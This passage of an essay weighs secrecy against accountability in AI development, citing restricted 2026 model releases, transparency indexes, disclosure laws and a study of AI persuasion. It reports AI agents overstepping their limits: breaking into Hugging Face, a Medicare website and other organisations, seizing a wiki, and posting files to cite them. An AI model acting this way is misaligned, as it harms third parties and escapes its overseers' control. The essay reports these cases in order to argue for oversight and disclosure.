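The public's reaction in 2026 is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. In Schneider's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how anger over data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled AI after the Hugging Face attack. By December, OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out what he thought AI legislation should include, according to Zvi. The companies may have been responding to public pressure, but they still chose how much to concede. A law requiring them to admit evaluators, with penalties for refusing, would be much stronger evidence that institutions can adapt.

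The optimistic view would also gain support if open-weight models stayed within a few months of the best private systems while both improved, and if new companies kept reaching the frontier. Stronger support would come from repeated cases in which people without money or staff used AI to find wrongdoing in public records and officials changed course as a result. The view would look weaker if the gap between private and public systems widened, if a crash left fewer cloud companies, or if armies and police forces adopted AI much faster than hospitals did. It would also look weaker if AI helped people uncover repeated scandals without consequences, because that would suggest the public could see wrongdoing but no longer had the power to make officials act.

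Governments will have to make some decisions before they have this evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, partly because restrictions tend to leave fewer companies in control. They acknowledge that if their view of AI is wrong, releasing models openly could lead to the release of an uncontrollable system. Restricting AI could reduce that danger but would concentrate power, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

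## The argument for secrecy and for keeping advanced AI in few hands

Some people would accept having fewer companies in control of advanced AI if that made it safer. An AI system that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in. People who favour restriction think a few such abilities would be dangerous if many people had them, and that publishing how a system works helps attackers and rivals copy it. They also expect companies with many competitors to skimp on precautions. Someone who cares a great deal about democracy can believe all this and want only a handful of vetted organisations to hold the most capable systems.

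### Inventions nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black one only by luck.

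Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government that banned nuclear physics would have had the same problem, because it could not have told the public its reason.

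Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, or solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

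Reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe would do little to lower the risk. Suppose a million people would use a weapon of mass destruction, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the million would lower the chance of devastation only from 100 to 95 per cent, because log 500,000 ÷ log 1,000,000 is about 0.95. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

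Controlling the means may therefore be more effective. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. AI companies can similarly run a model on their own computers and watch what customers ask it to do.

Bostrom has much less faith in secrecy, which he calls "at best a stopgap measure", because others will make the same discovery. A stopgap can still be useful. For example, if a new technology needs rare skills or equipment for its first few years, screening the people who have them could buy time to develop other protections. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against.

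Bostrom's more general solution is for states to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack in preparation, and for a worldwide authority to restrain the states. He imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones. AI would flag suspicious behaviour and officers would decide how to respond, while other people and AI systems watched the officers. He concedes that this could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government taken over by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

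His argument also justifies only a capacity to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, so it gives an AI company no reason to hide its lobbying or its deals with governments.

### Dangers that concentration might reduce

Although 80,000 Hours wants to prevent extreme power concentration, it lists three other risks that concentration might reduce. A company with no competitors would face no commercial pressure to neglect safety. Great powers could not go to war with one another if one country held all the power. And fewer people would be able to use AI to make biological weapons or other dangerous technologies.

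One argument for keeping advanced AI in few hands is that each additional holder adds to the risk of disaster. If each organisation with a dangerous system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year, ten organisations would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one, and a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance. But this calculation assumes that every holder is equally dangerous. A sole holder could use the system to take over, which would be much harder if 999 others had it too. The calculation also leaves out holders who would use their systems for defence.

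80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce the same risks without concentrating power. It also worries that rivals who expected one project to end up in charge might take bigger gambles to avoid losing. Some measures would help with both those risks and concentrated power. For example, an audit for hidden aims in an AI system could find those an executive had planted as well as those that arose by accident. 80,000 Hours concludes that it is unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

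80,000 Hours also considers the argument that life under a few rulers might be tolerable, but does not find it very convincing. The argument is that AI could make everyone rich, and that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. But such rulers would also have no reason to listen to anyone, because L would be zero in the condition p × L > C. People's welfare would depend entirely on their rulers' goodwill.

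There is some evidence on whether competition makes companies careless in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and held back one large training run until 28 August. So a company with strong rivals can still slow down, but OpenAI did so only after its systems had broken into another company.

### Restricted releases in 2026

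By autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each offering the public a model with some of its riskiest abilities blocked and giving selected organisations a version with fewer restrictions.

In June, Anthropic began offering the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable, the public version, passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had some of these safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government. The company described their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. TechSpot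 reports that Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1 for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations. At first, only some in the United States could use it, according to tbreak.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It wanted to stop criminals from using these abilities and the model from using them without permission. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cyber functions first, with other defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, the ordinary version refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further safeguards that might catch the requests the model doesn't refuse.

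Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It gave a version without cyber guardrails to trusted defenders and its own teams, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google argued that it could release such capabilities safely only in phases, and it was still adjusting the safeguards with early testers' help. The defenders got access through a scheme that, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, gives priority to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google checks applicants' backgrounds, forbids them to share or resell access, and requires them to track which employees use the model.

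Google soon released Argon to the wider public, on 13 October, as Koray Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company also planned to admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*, and only vetted defenders would get the version without cyber guardrails.

These restrictions are much narrower than keeping a whole model secret. A paying customer could use Argon for coding, law or science two weeks after Google announced it. The restrictions also fit Bostrom's idea of putting protection first, because defenders with a head start can repair software before attackers find its flaws. But the companies' own staff still have the freest access, and defenders outside the chosen group face the same attackers with weaker tools. For example, a hospital abroad could not have used Mythos 5.1 at first,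 however careful it was.

The companies also have commercial reasons to control access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. Google DeepMind tells organisations that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud account team. Fable 5's safeguards also covered distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic could argue that a copy might lack Fable 5's safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects the company from competitors. These commercial interests don't prove that the safety reasons are insincere, but they make a company's word weak evidence that a particular restriction is necessary.

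### Who decides who may work at the frontier

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he argues that safety has become a reason to let a handful of private companies choose who can work with the best systems, which research is permissible and how much of the technology everyone else can see.

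Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected that Anthropic was changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem is that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

The reversal shows that outside criticism can work, but the researchers could object only because they knew about the policy. A user who got a slightly worse answer would probably have blamed the model or her own question, and would have had no reason to complain.

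Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants many more researchers to do this with advanced AI. He is right about most safety research, such as studying why a system ignores instructions. The comparison works less well for a black ball. Airlines can learn from a crash because the damage is limited, but the first use of a sufficiently terrible weapon might leave nobody able to learn from it.

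He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists would share computing power and the best available models. Researchers could then do important work without joining a private laboratory. He does not expect the commons to match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks having less money might push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

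A commons would train more people who could question the companies, and that alone may justify its cost. But if its members built a system as good at hacking as Astra, they too would have to decide who could use it. They might decide more fairly than a company would, especially if they published their rules and let people appeal, but they would still have to refuse some applicants.

### Dangerous details and accountable decisions

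A company can keep a dangerous method secret and still tell the public what it has decided, how big it thinks the risk is and what has gone wrong. OpenAI did much of this with Astra. When the model discovered two previously unknown software flaws during a test, the company began reporting them privately to the people who maintain the software. Publishing the details would have helped attackers. OpenAI also released information that would not teach anyone how to hack a browser. It announced in August that it could not rule out its highest cyber risk rating for Astra, and in September that Astra had reached it. It also published an embarrassing result about another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of one set of tests run without the usual safeguards.

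Google was less open in July, when it limited an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. It did not publish its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Publishing very detailed criteria might help an impostor apply, but a general description would let a rejected hospital ask whether Google had treated it fairly.

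A rough way to sort such information is to compare what an attacker and the public could each do with it:

| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for an attack | High | Low |
| The exact signals that trigger a safeguard | High | Low, except through an expert inspector |
| A risk rating and the company's confidence in it | Usually low | High |
| Who has access and why | Fairly low | High |
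| What happened in an incident | High until someone fixes the flaw, then low | High |

Whether secrecy is justified can change over time. Help Net Security reports that Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, and that Google did not name the software or disclose whether anyone had fixed it. Withholding the name protects patients until all the hospitals have installed a fix, but after that it mainly protects the software maker's reputation. Companies could keep secrets like this for a limited period, set in advance.

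Szilard's dilemma is a case where the distinction fails. If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, news that an easy bomb existed would lead people to look for it. Competitors can likewise learn from a risk rating what is possible. A company or government might then have a good reason to hide even the decision, but it would also benefit from claiming to have one, so somebody else would need to check the claim.

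### Showing the secrets to inspectors

An AI inspectorate could privately read a company's full test results, question its engineers and try to get round its safeguards, then publish its verdict without the details an attacker would need. The European court's ruling on credit scores already allows something similar for trade secrets.

The arrangements in 2026 fell well short of this. Google took part in the US government's process for examining models before release, but that process was voluntary. Governments are among the customers Google most wants in Fairwind, and an agency that is eager to use a system may be reluctant to delay it. A better inspectorate would be independent of the agencies that buy AI, and the law would require companies to answer its questions.

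Even then, most people could not check the inspectors' work. They would have to trust the inspectors instead of the company, and the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt shows how badly misplaced such trust can be.

The value of a clean report depends on how often the inspector would have caught a problem. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is hiding something serious. If the inspector would find it 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If the inspector sees only what the company hands over and would find the problem 20 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent, even if it is worded identically.

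People can learn something about the inspectors without learning the secrets. They can find out whether the inspectors have the power to seize records, who pays them, where they used to work and how many problems they have found. Another team could plant known faults in a test system and publish how many the inspectors caught. Parliament could let the opposition appoint some of the inspectors, so that a cover-up would require political rivals to cooperate.

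With more inspectors, more people could leak. If five separate bodies each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 per cent. Inspectors could lower this risk by working on the company's premises and taking no copies of the model. They could often test whether a safeguard works without learning how to build the system behind it.

An inspector who finds a serious problem may also be unable to explain it to voters, who then cannot put informed pressure on the company. The inspectorate would therefore need its own power to delay a release or impose a penalty, and the right to publish its verdict over the company's objections. People would still have to trust the inspectors, but they could judge them by their record and press parliament to replace them. In a case like Szilard's, even the verdict might reveal too much to publish, and the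 public would then not know that there had been anything to inspect.

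## How much outsiders can see of AI companies

The five arguments disagree on three questions: how much outsiders can see of what AI companies do, how much of it they understand, and whether anyone in power has to respond to them. On the first question, Stix and colleagues expect the most important systems to stay hidden inside the companies that build them, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect anything that matters to become visible once somebody uses it. Company documents, disclosure laws and the AI incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about who is right.

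### What companies publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities, Kapoor among them, have scored AI companies on how much they reveal about their main models. They began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which covered ten companies, and hoped that the scores would encourage companies to share more. (A foundation model is a large general model on which people build other products.)

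*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. A company gets a point for each adequate answer. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

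| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores rose in every part of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), largely because companies revealed new information in the reports they wrote for it. The fall in scores in 2025 overstates how much less open companies became. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague list of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The researchers also wrote almost half the reports themselves, and those scored about half as high as the rest, partly because only a company can reveal new information about itself.

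Even so, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in 2025, and some had stopped answering questions they answered before. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, no longer gave the size of its training data. Companies probably did become less open, but not by as much as the averages suggest.

AI companies are most secretive about training data. They earned 15 per cent of the available points on its size, languages and subject matter, and on whether outsiders could inspect or recreate it. They earned 26 per cent on computing power, 25 per cent on how much people use the model and for what, and 29 per cent on who depends on it. The questions on dependence cover which businesses use the model most and what its five largest government contracts are, which is close to what someone worried about concentrated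 power would want to know. Companies earned 69 per cent on their rules for users.

Good test results are also hard to interpret. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Only four of the 13 companies assessed their model's risks before release and published the results at release.

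IBM scored 95 for openness, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. These customers can also put pressure on the company by threatening to buy from someone else. Someone using a chatbot at home has much less use for a list of data sources and is unlikely to leave because the company doesn't provide one.

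IBM may also have had less to hide. It said its model cost about $10 million, which is tiny by the standards of the largest AI companies. The companies that disclosed least about their computing power probably used the most. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published their models' weights and still finished in the bottom half, so publishing weights does not guarantee openness.

Anthropic withheld answers to 27 questions, saying each time that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing, for example, that exact figures for computing power could help others reverse-engineer its models. Some secrecy of this kind is reasonable, but both companies did describe how they protect their models from theft, even though they could easily have cited security as a reason not to.

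Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 questions and missed information they had found on eight. People still had to discard material that only looked relevant. This is decent evidence that AI can reduce the work of scrutinizing companies, though the agent could find only what companies had published.

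The index has limits that a better search would not fix. A company earns a point for giving an adequate answer, which may not be accurate. A figure for water use counts as much as a risk assessment. The 2025 scores also describe models that companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Most importantly for the argument about secrecy, the researchers score a company's main released model, so a company would lose no points for keeping a much better one to itself.

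### What the law makes companies reveal

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how European and US rules apply to unreleased AI systems. It covers the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. The paper finds gaps in which systems the rules cover, when companies have to reassess them, and what regulators can find out.

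The European act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper, following an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, think that a system used to speed up commercial AI development would not qualify for the exemption, but this reading is untested. California and New York both require large developers to review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. The Senate bill would prohibit companies from deploying systems that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so the ban would not apply to a system used only inside the company.

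Timing is a problem because companies can change internal systems every day, and these systems have no customers who would notice and complain. The European code and both state laws largely let companies judge which changes are big enough to report. A company might, for example, report only changes that raise a model's score on some test of ability by more than 10 per cent. If it improved the score by 1 per cent every working day, it would report none of these changes, yet after three months the score would be about 87 per cent higher. California and New York require quarterly reports, which would catch some of this, but only after the fact and in summary.

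To decide whether a law applies to an AI system, regulators need to know how capable the system is and what the company does with it, but they often cannot demand those facts until they know that the law applies. Systems used only inside a company may also escape the reviews, complaints and outside research that released products attract. New York's law helps a little by requiring large developers to register every two years. Officials can learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies are running.

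| Rules as of January 2026 | What the public sees | What only officials see | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data | Detailed reports on released models; for internal ones, mainly a general safety framework; serious incidents | Officials, who can request more documents if they know what to ask for |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report before the release of a new model | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Nobody independent, though some staff have whistleblower protection |
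| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Nobody independent |
| US Senate bill | Little directly; Congress would get annual updates | Code, training data and model weights on request | The Department of Energy, once it knows whom to ask |

The two state laws go furthest on internal use, but the public learns mostly about a company's procedures. A published framework must explain how the company assesses the dangers of using its own models. Officials receive only a confidential summary of the assessments, without the underlying test results.

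Some of these rules took effect later, and others have not yet taken effect. The European penalties were due to start in August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could supply some of the independent checking that the California and New York laws lacked when Kwon and Casper examined them.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

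On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. According to the government, the agent did not reach any personal information. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Kwon and Casper had been worried about this kind of system in January. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

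OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the event, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, but the documents put it in June.)

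The public waited 98 days to learn what OpenAI's agent had done. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government, which took another 14 to tell the public. A legal deadline for disclosure would shorten only the time between OpenAI noticing and telling the government. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, or by 27 August under California's 15-day limit. But both limits apply to "critical safety incidents", which might not include reading health statistics. The reports would also have gone to officials in New York or California, not to the Australian government.

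OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia checked only once a day, so nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent. That may have been sensible while his staff were still checking the damage, but it left the public waiting for information from a company and a government that both had reasons to be embarrassed. More details came out on 23 November, when the minister released the documents that Senator Fatima Payman had requested.

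Other incidents became public in different ways. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the main dates for the attack on Hugging Face, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes the German wiki incident, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* covers the two oldest cases here.

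| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model put a file online so that it could cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents shared working files over the public internet | April 2026 | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before the press reported it | Early September | Reuters |
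| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare site | 18 June | By 12 August | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September | OpenAI told the government; the prime minister told the public |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's part later that month | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

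News came out fastest when the victim was monitoring its own computers. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. In both cases OpenAI learned late what its agents had done, and a disclosure rule cannot make a company report something it has not noticed.

OpenAI knew about the German wiki but chose not to disclose it, on the grounds that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. According to The Business Times, OpenAI also acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

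On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published six incident reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can now flag a case, and the company's safety teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no timetable for complex ones.

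The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex. The Medicare case, which the six reports did not appear to mention, presumably would have too. It makes some sense not to set a firm deadline for complex cases, because a victim may need time to make repairs before anyone publishes details. But although OpenAI promises an initial notice as soon as possible when a case affects somebody else, its firm deadlines cover the incidents that matter least.

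The framework is better than deciding case by case whether to say anything, and OpenAI wants to work out more objective criteria with regulators and other developers. In Bovens's terms, though, it still lacks a forum. OpenAI investigates, chooses what to publish and faces no penalty if it misses its own targets. It also warns that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave. Readers cannot tell whether six incidents came from closer to a thousand agent runs, which would be alarming, or several billion, which might be a very good record.

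### Whistleblowers, auditors and embedded evaluators

Employees can see things that no published report contains. California's law requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and to give monthly updates to anyone who raises one. Its whistleblower protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a lawyer who learned of a secret deal with a minister might well not be covered. New York's law had no such protection when Kwon and Casper reviewed it.

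Whistleblowing also works less well as AI replaces staff. If 100 people know about a problem and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, at least one will almost certainly do so. If only five people know, the chance is about 23 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, but a report is still less likely when fewer people know. Even strong legal protection for employees will achieve little in a department that has hardly any staff. Those who remain must also recognise that something is wrong and be willing to risk their careers.

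Auditors do not have to wait for an employee to come forward. The value of Illinois's audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. If they get only a company's written procedures, they can confirm that a review took place but not whether it was any good. With test results and usage records, they could repeat some of the tests and look for systems the company had not mentioned. They also need to send their findings to somebody other than the company, or a critical report can disappear, as PwC's did in the Robodebt case.

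An annual audit would give only a snapshot of systems that change daily. Kwon and Casper therefore suggest that companies keep auditable records of every modification, and that regulators get periodic access to inspect them. They point to American nuclear power stations, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. That arrangement is much closer than an annual audit to having an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company and watches its systems before release.

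Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. In the Medicare case, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident log would have known about the incident by 12 August and could have asked why nobody had written to Australia. Before then, OpenAI had not noticed anything itself, so evaluators would have been less help unless they were free to search the agents' records on their own.

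The usefulness of outside evaluators would depend heavily on their contracts, which would need to give them the right to speak without the company's permission. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, perhaps when they have found a problem. A nuclear power station cannot dismiss its inspectors, because they work for a public regulator.

Kwon and Casper accept that forced disclosure could leak companies' trade secrets. They note that regulators of banks and medicines already handle confidential material, although this takes secure premises and expert staff. They also discuss having the law cover systems based on what they do, such as work the organisation relies on, instead of whether the company calls them research. Requiring a review before an internal system could exceed a set amount of computing power would be harder to dodge, but it might catch harmless systems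 and miss dangerous ones.

These measures would do little without penalties. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue, a ban on outside releases until a company's internal systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe those systems. The ban looks the most promising, because a company that hides an internal system usually still has products to sell, and a regulator can see those products and block their release until the company discloses the system. The ban would fail against a company that no longer needed customers, which is the case Stix and colleagues fear most.

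### Seeing is not controlling

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, dispute the assumption behind most disclosure rules that people who can see inside a system can understand it and therefore govern it. They argue that disclosure achieves little against an organisation that feels no shame and has nothing to lose. Like Pasquale, they warn that it can bury the important facts, and they object that it leaves ordinary people to interpret what is disclosed. The information also goes out of date as a system changes. They would examine the people and institutions that build and use a system, not only its code.

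The Foundation Model Transparency Index supports much of this. Its researchers published three rounds of scores. After the second, most of the best-known companies became less open and suffered no obvious consequences. The number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to seven, and one that declined said its team was too busy. Kwon and Casper's worry about systems that change between reports also resembles Ananny and Crawford's earlier point about time.

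But in the Medicare case, the information reached a government with the power to act on it. Once Australia knew about the access, it took the website offline, demanded explanations from OpenAI and began considering whether the company had committed a crime. It could do none of this in July, when it did not yet know. In the condition p × L > C, disclosure raised p, and the government could already impose a large L.

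Their argument is therefore more a guide to designing disclosure than a reason to give up on it. A legislator can ask who will use each piece of information and what they could do with it. The list of a model's largest government contracts would be useful to a parliamentary committee, which can question the minister who signed them. A quarterly risk summary is less useful if the office that receives it has no staff who can test its claims. Looking across the system, as Ananny and Crawford recommend, would also mean asking who decided not to report the German wiki, something no amount of access to the model would reveal.

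### Estimating what nobody has disclosed

Comparing two independent counts of incidents can give a rough idea of how many remain hidden, which a single count cannot. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, putting it back and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If a company disclosed 20 incidents in a year, and outside investigators working separately found ten, five of which were on the company's list, the company would have disclosed half of what the outsiders found. If it disclosed half of all incidents, there were about 40, of which about 15 appear on neither list.

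The method would miss incidents that left no trace outside the company. For those, the second list would have to come from auditors or embedded evaluators who drew their own random sample of internal records. The company would also need to publish its number of agent runs so that people could calculate the rate of incidents per run.

Researchers would also need to know when staff began to rely on each system, when officials heard about it and when the public could use it. For each incident, they would need the four dates given in the Medicare documents. Governments could release the confidential quarterly summaries after two or three years, when most of the commercial secrets would be out of date. Anyone could then compare what a company had told officials with what it had told the public at the time.

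Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason for their confidence if the auditors' samples mostly matched the companies' own lists and the best internal systems reached the public within a few months. If auditors kept finding important systems that the companies' summaries left out, Stix and colleagues would be closer to the truth.

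## How AI systems affect what the public understands

Few people will read an AI company's risk summary or search its list of incidents. Many will ask an AI intermediary, an AI system through which people get news, advice or summaries of what institutions do. A good answer may help them notice things to question that they would otherwise have missed, but a misleading or incomplete one adds to the epistemic interference that worries Hadshar. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's answers, but they know much less about how chatbots affect the questions people think of asking.

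### What people ask chatbots about politics

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025, after checking the method against human coders. About 3.9 per cent of the conversations were political, under a broad definition that includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a government agency. People wanted information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they wanted to give an opinion.

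This is mildly encouraging, because someone drafting a complaint has already found something to question and somebody to send it to, and the chatbot spares her learning official language. But the people in these records had agreed to share their conversations or had published them, so anyone with a sensitive question about an employer or a ministry is probably missing. The records also can't show whether people would have asked the same questions elsewhere.

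*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative survey of 2,499 eligible voters in Britain, taken just after the general election of July 2024. About 13 per cent had used a chatbot to look up politics or current affairs before the vote, and 87 per cent of these users considered chatbots accurate. When the survey asked about sources of political information in general, 9 per cent named chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television.

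### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

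The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, then tried again.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
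| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

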